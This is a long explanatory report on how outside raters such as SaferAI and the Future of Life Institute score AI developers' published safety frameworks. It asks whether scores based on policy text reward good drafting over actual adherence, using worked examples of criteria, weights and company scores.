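# Whether Document-Based AI Safety Ratings Reward Well-Written Rather Than Well-Followed Frameworks

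## Safety frameworks, the organisations that rate them, and the complaint

AI safety ratings are scores or grades that outside organisations give AI developers for how well they manage severe risks from their models, such as helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Raters rarely see inside the companies, so much of what they grade is text that the companies publish about themselves. A document-based rating rests mainly on such text. Critics object that such a rating can reward a company for writing a good safety policy whether or not the company follows it, and at least one rater concedes that its scores have this weakness.

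A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) expect a framework to cover how the company finds risks, how much risk it will accept and how it measures that, what safeguards it will apply, and who decides and who checks the decision. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that scores frameworks.

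### A threshold and its safeguard

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which require a response when a model reaches a stated threshold of capability or risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reproduces an example from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI commits to withhold deployment until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to have security controls in place while it develops the model. A model reaches the higher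 "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Applying "meaningful" and "sufficiently" takes a good deal of judgement, and OpenAI makes those judgements itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind the thresholds, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommends removing that power in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Stelling and colleagues hold frameworks to a stricter version of the same logic. They want a framework to pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of how well the safeguards work, and to explain why a given level of protection would keep the remaining risk within what the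 company has said it will accept. They also want the company to commit in advance to pausing if it cannot reach that level of protection.

### How frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own on 19 September of that year. The practice became an international norm, at least on paper, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliges signatories to publish a framework by the following summit, held in France in February 2025. They must set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot. Separate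 clauses commit them to adhere to these commitments and to explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in assessing whether they do.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported on 19 February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original signatories. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, still had no published framework, and it urged the French signatory Mistral to publish a full one.

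Companies also revise their published frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy included a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic dropped this core commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Four more versions followed by July, and Anthropic now describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework". The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or voided similar pledges. A score therefore applies to a particular version of a framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, the highest of their twelve scores, for version 2.2, from May 2025.

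### Why the text now has legal weight

Publishing a framework was voluntary everywhere until recently. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026), also requires frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show compliance with the AI Act by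 signing its Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to the EU AI Office. From August 2026, Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American laws let companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. Gallagher, who draws on the Midas Project's tracking, regards this as the laws' chief defect, though she also reports that the policy writer Dean Ball disagrees because he thinks the technology is moving too fast for legislators to set good standards. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. Stelling and colleagues knew of both documents and based Anthropic's 34% score on the Responsible Scaling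 Policy because it is more comprehensive.

### Who rates, and on what evidence

Five ratings come up most often, and they assess very different things. SaferAI scores frameworks as written. The Future of Life Institute gives a panel of experts a broader set of material, including answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned for the latest edition. AI Lab Watch is the project of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, and has not been updated since September 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades disclosure. For its latest edition, seven companies submitted reports on their main models and the index's own team prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The Midas Project's tracker grades signatories against the promises they made in Seoul.

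| Rating | Publisher | Latest edition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework ratings | SaferAI | Updated July 2026 | The text of the frameworks |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Summer 2026 (July) | Company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a company survey |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | 15 September 2025, unmaintained since | Public information on many safety practices, including model cards and research output |
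| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), with other universities | December 2025 | What companies disclose, on 100 indicators |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | February 2025 | Signatories' follow-through on the Seoul promises |

None of the five appears to have a newer edition. The Future of Life Institute still lists its Summer 2026 edition on its home page, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October, treats the 2025 transparency index as the current one.

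The choice of evidence changes the ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their exclusive focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework contains more detailed promises on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording such as "may consider", which leaves the company free not to act. The other two raters also counted evidence such as published safety research. The transparency index is even less closely tied to the frameworks. Exame reports that IBM led it with 95 points out of 100, yet IBM is not on METR's list of companies with a frontier safety framework.

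### Text, adherence and effect

A rating could try to measure three properties that the word "safety" tends to conflate. The first is the quality of the text, meaning whether it sets specific thresholds, names safeguards in advance and identifies the decision-makers. The second is adherence, or how closely the company does what its framework says. The third is effect, or whether doing so reduces risk.

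OpenAI's biological threshold shows how the quality of a framework's text, the company's adherence to it and its effect on safety can differ. A reader can judge the text from the document alone, by checking how precisely it defines a novice and what "sufficiently minimize" commits the company to. Judging adherence requires knowing whether OpenAI ran adequate tests on a particular model, what the tests showed, and whether the safeguards were working on the day of release. The effect depends on whether those safeguards would stop a determined novice, and a company could keep every promise in its framework and still have filters that a patient user can get round. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method. Under that method, a company can score well for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if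 it then chooses an auditor without the expertise or independence to do it.

Leaving effect aside for the moment, text and adherence give four combinations.

| | The company follows it | The company does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong text** | Specific promises, kept. Text-only score: high | Specific promises, broken. Text-only score: high |
| **Weak text** | Vague promises, kept at little cost. Text-only score: low | Vague promises, broken, though few outsiders could prove it. Text-only score: low |

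A text-only score cannot distinguish between the two cells in either row. It also ranks a company that breaks specific promises above one that keeps modest ones, which bothers critics most. Stelling and colleagues score commitments at face value, without checking whether companies keep them, and accept that this may overrate firms "with detailed commitments and poor follow-through". Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

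Ratings can also err in the other direction, which the table does not show. A company that does more than its framework asks, but has written little of it down, can score below a rival with weaker practices and better documents. Stelling and colleagues accept this too, but it troubles them less because, they argue, their criteria cover practices a developer ought to document publicly anyway.

The bottom right-hand cell is odd because a company that has written only that it "may consider" pausing breaks nothing if it never pauses. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like this in most frameworks, applied to decisions as serious as halting development. Vague commitments are harder to break, so a simple count of broken promises would be biased against companies that promised something definite.

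### The complaint and the reply

The complaint makes two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that a text-only score does not measure conduct, which follows from how such a score works and which SaferAI's researchers do not dispute. The second is that this matters in practice, because companies get credit for promises they do not keep and learn to write for the grader. Jimmy Pham, quoted in the Midas Project's February 2025 release, warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputation. Gallagher traces the problem to an arrangement in which companies write their own rules and judge their own performance, with commercial pressure always pushing in the same direction.

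Some of the evidence cited for the second claim is weaker than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a "persistent gap" between published frameworks and actual safety practices. But the failings it listed, such as the absence of measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards, are largely faults a reader could find in the documents. The 2026 edition concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and supports this by contrasting what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public with their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't show whether they followed their frameworks, which takes case-by-case evidence.

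Defenders of grading the text argue that nobody can check a promise that a company never wrote down. Alaga and colleagues (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, an early proposal for scoring these documents from A to F, hoped that comparison would "promote a race to the top". Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary language because a framework is useful partly for settling, before a risk appears, what the company will do about it, so that staff, regulators and the public can hold the company to it later. If a framework sets an explicit limit on acceptable risk, people can also see when the company loosens it. The Seoul promises were in writing and had a deadline, and without both the Midas Project could not have reported in February 2025 that most signatories had fallen short. Likewise, a company can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its framework only if someone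 can point to a sentence in it and show that the company broke it. On this view, a high text score means that outsiders have something definite to check, not that the company has behaved well.

The strength of the reply depends on whether anyone does the checking. Stelling and colleagues concede that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with sparse documents from a careless one with good documents. The Future of Life Institute uses far more than framework text, but it still says that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful. Gallagher grants the defenders a good deal. She doubts that auditing alone would help, because an auditor who asked whether Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably answer yes. She says the document was "designed to be easy to pass".

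## How a score is made from a framework's text

SaferAI's ratings depend more completely on text than the other four do, and its researchers published their working, so a reader can trace a sentence in a company's policy to the company's grade. Stelling and colleagues read the twelve frameworks that signatories of the Seoul commitments had published, more than 100 pages in all, and marked each one against 65 criteria. Each of the 780 marks has a written rationale that quotes the framework, and the rationales total over 100,000 words.

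The rating criteria come from a risk management scheme that SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, and colleagues adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation (the risk a company will accept and the thresholds it sets), risk treatment (its safeguards and how it monitors them) and risk governance.

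The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by their own view of importance. One researcher marked the first three dimensions and a second marked governance. Two others checked every mark for consistency between companies, and the team discussed the marks until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable readers could still differ, especially over ambiguous passages, and they published their rationales so readers could judge for themselves. Because the team settled most of its disagreements before publishing, the final marks don't show how much two readers working separately would have differed.

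### The scale

Each criterion gets one of seven marks. The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because, the researchers argue, distinguishing a complete absence from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

| Mark | How the framework deals with the criterion | What the scale adds about the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Does not mention it | No sign that the company has considered it |
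| 10% | Barely acknowledges it | Almost no detail on implementation or planning |
| 25% | Addresses it in part, with sparse detail | Some sign of early thinking about implementation |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately, with important gaps | Evidence of partial implementation |
| 75% | Addresses it well, in substantial detail | Implementation appears thorough |
| 90% | Addresses it excellently and comprehensively | Implementation appears complete and mature |
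| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard | Implementation is exemplary |

The right-hand column is a problem because reading a policy can't show whether a company has implemented it. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, got 90% on external audit for committing to annual outside audits of its compliance. Read literally, that score means G42's auditing appears complete and mature, but the researchers had only read a promise to hold audits.

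The wording carried over into the press. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures "in an exemplary fashion". This fairly paraphrases SaferAI's own scale, but it presents a grade for a document as a grade for conduct. The trade publication MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) likewise described developers as generally improving their "risk-management practices". SaferAI could remove much of the confusion by rewording the scale so that 100% means an exemplary commitment.

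Companies can also receive the same mark for commitments with quite different strengths and weaknesses. Firm wording earns more than discretionary language, but there is no fixed deduction. On the criterion for whether a company will stop development if it cannot make its safeguards good enough, four companies shared the top mark of 50%. Meta clearly promised to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from a rival could release Meta from the promise. OpenAI promised to halt at its Critical threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had deployed. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. A reader who cares about binding promises would probably not rate xAI level with Meta here, and the researchers call xAI's commitment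 heavily hedged.

A company can sometimes earn marks without making a firm promise itself. On certain criteria, SaferAI scores both the company's internal work and work by outsiders, and uses the higher score. It reasons that an auditor who verifies what a company does can hold it to account even if the company's public wording is loose. But SaferAI judges outside checks by what the framework says about them, without examining the checks themselves.

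### From one checklist to the total

Criterion 2.1.1.1 covers whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. To satisfy the checklist, a framework must clearly state a tolerance for each type of risk. The company may do this in words, such as by describing a scenario it will not allow, and may use different units for different risks, such as economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. SaferAI has argued since 2024 that a company that sets any capability threshold has chosen a level of acceptable risk, whether it says so or not. In SaferAI's experience, disputes over whether a safeguard is adequate are often disagreements about that level.

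Meta got the highest mark, 75%, because its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes Meta must strive to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it named a figure for misuse, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10%. Its thresholds refer to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and the company expressly declined to set a tolerance for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

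A score sheet in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), with the same numbering, gives the weights needed to turn these marks into points. Criterion 2.1.1.1 is one of three on defining a tolerance, each worth a third. The other two ask for the tolerance in numbers, partly and then fully. Together the three make up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance, and the process by which the company chose it makes up the rest. Setting a tolerance is 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total. So the weight of criterion 2.1.1.1 in the overall score is

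0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.33 ≈ 2.3%,

against an average of about 1.5% across the 65 criteria. The same weights reproduce a result in the later paper. OpenAI's marks on the three criteria in the sheet are 50%, 10% and 0%, which average 20%, and 80% of that is 16%. Stelling and colleagues report 16% for OpenAI on setting a tolerance.

If Google DeepMind matched Meta's 75% on this criterion, its total would rise by about 1.5 points. Google DeepMind's total is 20% and Meta's is 21%, and the gap calculated from the published dimension scores is also one point. Google DeepMind could therefore overtake Meta by adding a few sentences saying which outcomes it regards as intolerable.

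This is not obviously a fault in the rating. A company gives the public a risk tolerance by stating one, so on this criterion better text is most of what SaferAI wants. The same is true of publishing thresholds or a detailed account of how an attack might unfold. But a company can describe audits, committees and safety drills without ever putting them into practice. The complaint about document-based ratings is much stronger for these criteria, which include most of the governance criteria.

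Between the 2025 sheet and the paper, Meta's mark on this criterion fell from 90% to 75% and xAI's from 90% to 50%. xAI replaced a draft framework with a final version in August 2025, which may explain part of its drop. A change in the criterion's wording may also have lowered the marks. The sheet required a tolerance covering "most" risks, while the paper requires one covering all of them. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed so that scores can be compared over time, but small wording changes like this one make those comparisons less reliable than they appear.

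### What the twelve companies scored

These scores predate the July 2026 update of SaferAI's ratings.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
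| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural for a young industry measured against ones with decades of practice. They chose it anyway because regulators and investors may expect companies' frameworks to serve the same purpose as risk management frameworks in aviation or nuclear power.

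The low marks are also evidence against the cruder complaint that smooth prose is enough to score well. Most frameworks define their thresholds with vague phrases like "meaningful uplift", and SaferAI gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for putting numbers on those thresholds. No company got more than 10% for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get round them. A company trying to raise its score by redrafting would have to make specific statements that other people could quote back to it.

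Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary framework would get if it matched the highest mark any company earned on each criterion, with the same weights. Versions of the paper put it at 51% and at 54%. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation, one of the four dimensions, for which the paper gives both 28% and 39%. The other three ceilings are 47%, 54% and 75%, so the average is 51% with the first figure and 54% with the second. The 54% total looks right, because 28% is OpenAI's own score on that dimension and OpenAI did not have the best mark on every criterion in it.

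The typical company could roughly triple its score by adopting provisions its competitors have already published. The researchers present this as good news because it means higher scores are feasible now. They add that closing the gap could make a substantial difference to safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The safety claim depends heavily on that assumption, which the scores do not test. A critic would describe a hypothetical framework combining these provisions as a collection of passages to copy.

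Copying competitors' frameworks is not enough to score well on some criteria, because no company has made the required commitment. All twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write about their models, and none scored above 10% on the one for having a process to discover new kinds of risk.

### Why SaferAI stopped reading everything else

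For SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, researchers read everything relevant that a company had published, including system cards and research papers. They scored risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation from 0 to 5, but did not grade internal governance. By July 2025 they were rating frameworks alone, a change for which Stelling and colleagues give three reasons.

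The researchers' main argument for leaving out system cards and papers is that these may record something a company did once, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful behaviour without a fixed list, in research from 2022. If the practice doesn't appear in Anthropic's current framework, the researchers can't tell whether it continues or was an experiment that ended. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a system card is at least some evidence that a test took place. Leaving it out means relying on a company's promises instead of one of the few kinds of evidence of practice that it publishes.

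They also wanted a fairer comparison. Large companies publish far more than small ones, so a rating based on everything they publish could favour whoever wrote the most. Rating only the frameworks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Amazon got the top mark for security measures, 74%, largely because its framework devotes nearly three pages to them and names particular encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and got 0%. A company could use the same encryption as Amazon and leave it out of its framework, so these marks are not evidence that Amazon protects its models better than xAI does, though it may well do so.

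The remaining reason is that system cards vary in depth, even between models from one company, which makes them hard to mark consistently. The researchers say they chose rigour over scope.

The change of method makes it hard to compare the two rounds. Semafor reported that SaferAI "ran the same analysis" in 2024 and that Meta had since overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in 2024. MLex reported that Meta's score rose from 14% to 22%. Some of that may reflect a better framework from Meta. But SaferAI had also changed what it read, how it scored and which dimensions it counted, and each of these could change a company's score even if the company had changed nothing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Semafor also reported Google DeepMind's response that SaferAI had not taken all of the company's safety efforts into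 account, which was literally true given the narrower scope.

### Rewriting one dimension

Governance shows how far text alone can move a score. Google DeepMind's four dimension scores are 22%, 21%, 27% and 11%, which average 20%. Suppose it leaves its sections on identifying, analysing and treating risk exactly as they are and rewrites the governance section to match the best passages in its competitors' frameworks, so that its governance score rises from 11% to the ceiling of 75%. The average becomes

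(22 + 21 + 27 + 75) ÷ 4 ≈ 36%.

That would put Google DeepMind above Anthropic's 34% and first among the twelve. Anything above 67% would be enough, so it would not need the full 75%.

The new section would borrow from several companies. G42 describes a management committee of its chief responsible AI officer and other named roles (90%). OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group (90%), and a board that can reverse the leadership's decisions and has a safety committee to review them (90%). Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (75%) and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously (90%). NVIDIA describes regular safety drills (75%). Some of these passages are short. Naver, which came eleventh overall, also got 90% for board oversight by saying that the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions. Google DeepMind's framework currently refers to "appropriate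 corporate governance bodies" without saying what they are.

Raising Google DeepMind's risk analysis and evaluation score to its ceiling of 39% in the same way would add between four and five points to the total, compared with sixteen for governance. Because the four dimensions have equal weight, a company willing to borrow passages gains most in the dimension with the best ones available. SaferAI had hesitated to include governance at all, because in 2024 its researchers worried that governance arrangements affect everything else they were grading, so scoring them separately might count the same thing twice.

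A company could publish that rewritten section and score 36% in three situations. It may already have the committees and audits but never have described them, in which case the higher score would correct an earlier underrating. It may have set them up and then written about them, in which case the higher score would record a real improvement. Or it may have written the section without setting them up, and only then would the rating reward a framework for being well written rather than well followed.

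SaferAI argues in its defence that the third company takes a risk the others do not. To earn the marks, it has to commit publicly to a specific committee with specific powers or to an annual audit, and if it does not follow through, it has published something false. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but say that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. SB 53 also exposes large developers to fines for breaking their own frameworks. Broken governance promises are also among the easier ones to detect, because staff know whether a risk committee has ever met, and an annual external audit needs an auditor who can be identified.

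This is a good reply to the charge that a company could climb the ranking without giving anything up, but it is weaker against a company that does only what it wrote. Such a company can appoint a committee that meets and keeps minutes but never blocks a release. Nothing in its framework would be false, and it would keep its score.

SaferAI's researchers concede that a promised process may not be a good one, and their marks for audit show this. Anthropic got 75% for committing to an outside compliance review about once a year, though its framework limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that staff had written every report on time and sent it to the right people without assessing whether the safeguards in the reports would stop anyone. To judge the safeguards themselves, the researchers say they would need the company's internal documents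 and data on how the safeguards perform in use.

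## How broader indices mix policy text with evidence of practice

SaferAI now reads only frameworks, whereas the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index draws on almost any evidence of how companies handle risk. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff collected this evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts used it to assign grades. The evidence includes both policy documents and the companies' own accounts of their testing, so how much of a grade reflects practice depends on what each indicator covers and how the institute combines the indicators.

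### From the evidence to a grade

The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. They drew on system cards, policies, interviews, news coverage and results from outside benchmarks (standard sets of tests for models). Where public information was limited, they sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned. The panel includes machine learning professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford.

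Panellists graded the domains closest to their expertise, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute gave them a written standard for each letter, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. But it set no weights for the indicators inside a domain, so one panellist may treat the lack of an outside audit as decisive while another barely counts it. The institute averaged the panellists' grades in each domain, then took the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

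| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
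| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+, so the scorecard shows a C. Axios also reported a C in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), though the grade appears as a C+ in one passage of the institute's own report.

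The Safety Frameworks domain is where the text of a policy counts most directly, and it is one sixth of the total. A company that rose from a D to a B there, with everything else unchanged, would gain

(3.0 − 1.0) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33 points.

xAI is the company with a D. An extra 0.33 would lift it from 0.65 to about 0.98, which is a D- instead of an F, and would carry it past Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud into fifth place. It could do this without running one more test on its models.

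Near the top of the rankings, rewriting a framework changes a company's position less in the Future of Life Institute's index than in SaferAI's rating. In SaferAI's rating, a new governance section alone could take Google DeepMind from fifth place to first. In the Institute's index, raising the grade for its whole framework from a C to an A would give Google DeepMind a score of 2.34, just ahead of OpenAI but still behind Anthropic. This is an advantage of the broader method, although a company's policies also count in several of the other domains.

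### What the 37 indicators rest on

The domain names are a poor guide to how much of the index rests on text. The sorting below uses four kinds of evidence and is this report's own, not the institute's. Stated policy is what a company says it does, will do or believes. A company's own report of practice is its account of something it has done, such as a test described in a system card. Outside measurement is testing of the model by somebody else. Recorded conduct is an act that outsiders can confirm without taking the company's word for it, such as a product release, a lawsuit or a military contract.

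| Domain | Stated policy | Company's own report | Outside measurement | Recorded conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms (9) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety (4) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Governance & Accountability (4) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Information Sharing (10) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total (37)** | **13** | **9** | **4** | **11** |

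The stated-policy column includes the four framework indicators, along with those on existential-risk strategy, corporate structure, privacy terms, and the openness and quality of whistleblowing policies. It also includes incident-reporting commitments, leaders' statements about extreme risk, signature of the EU Code of Practice, and endorsement of an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The companies' own reports cover the six testing indicators, watermarking, monitoring of internally used models, and support for outside researchers.

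Some of these indicators could be classified differently. For example, the incident-reporting indicator covers track records as well as promises, and the military indicator covers a company's policy as well as its contracts. Reclassifying either would change the counts by only one.

On this count, 22 of the 37 indicators rest on the companies' own policies or self-reports, and only four rest on tests that someone else ran. The other 11 record conduct, but in six of them the recorded act is publishing or submitting a document: a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), a specification of how the model should behave, safety research, a report to the G7, a safety framework under the Seoul commitments, or the institute's own survey. Only five record conduct other than disclosure. They cover the release of model weights (the parameters that let anyone run and alter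 a model), safety incidents, military work, the treatment of whistleblowers and lobbying on regulation.

Averaging by domain tilts the index further towards text, because the four framework indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing. If panellists weighted every indicator equally within its domain, stated policy would make up

(0 + 1/9 + 4/4 + 1/4 + 3/4 + 4/10) ÷ 6 ≈ 42%

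of the overall score, although it accounts for only 35% of the indicators. Outside measurement would make up about 7%. The real shares are unknown, since panellists choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

### Testing: evidence of practice, from the company

The Future of Life Institute describes its Risk Assessment domain as covering "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". A framework may promise to test whether a model would help with biological weapons, but panellists grade this domain by looking at which tests the company reports running on its current flagship model, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether it released the version it tested. Google DeepMind, for instance, changed its model after the last round of tests but disclosed the changes.

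Checking practice can reveal a gap that reading the policy would miss. Anthropic describes uplift trials, controlled experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model, as part of its general process for assessing risk. It ran them for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.7, the model the panel assessed, it relied instead on expert red-teaming, automated tests of knowledge and skill, and long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself. Anthropic may have had good reasons to skip an expensive trial for a modest upgrade, but a rater who read only the description would have given credit for a trial that didn't happen. None of the nine companies ran an uplift trial on its assessed flagship model.

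The evidence still comes from the company being assessed, which is a weakness. The institute tries to address this with an independent-review indicator, which covers whether outside experts have checked the accuracy and quality of a company's own dangerous-capability tests. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned". Several companies let outsiders run separate tests before release. OpenAI lists Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British government's AI Security Institute, among others, and Meta also lists Apollo and SecureBio. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both state that they have the final say over what their system cards report about this work. OpenAI lets some evaluators publish separately, but it reviews anything that discusses the pre-release period.

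The survey adds some evidence that companies might not otherwise volunteer. In its response, OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess internal risks before such use begins. Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. A less candid company can leave the survey unanswered, as four did, but the institute gives companies some incentive to respond by making a completed survey one of the 37 indicators.

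The institute's grading standard for the domain also mixes how well a company looks for danger with how much danger there is. An A requires comprehensive, reproducible, independently reviewed tests and "no serious harm potential". An F describes a company with no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. A panellist who thought a company's tests excellent and its safeguards poor would have no obvious grade to give. SaferAI's scale has a similar fault.

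### Whistleblowing and Meta

The index separates policy from practice most clearly on whistleblowing. One indicator covers how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, and another compares that policy with international best practice. A third covers what has happened to people who spoke up, based on leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence.

The Future of Life Institute calls Meta's scores for policy quality "reasonable", but says Meta undermined them by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A rating based only on policy text would have given Meta credit for its policy without considering this conduct. Meta's governance grade was a D+. Reviewers also found a mismatch between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

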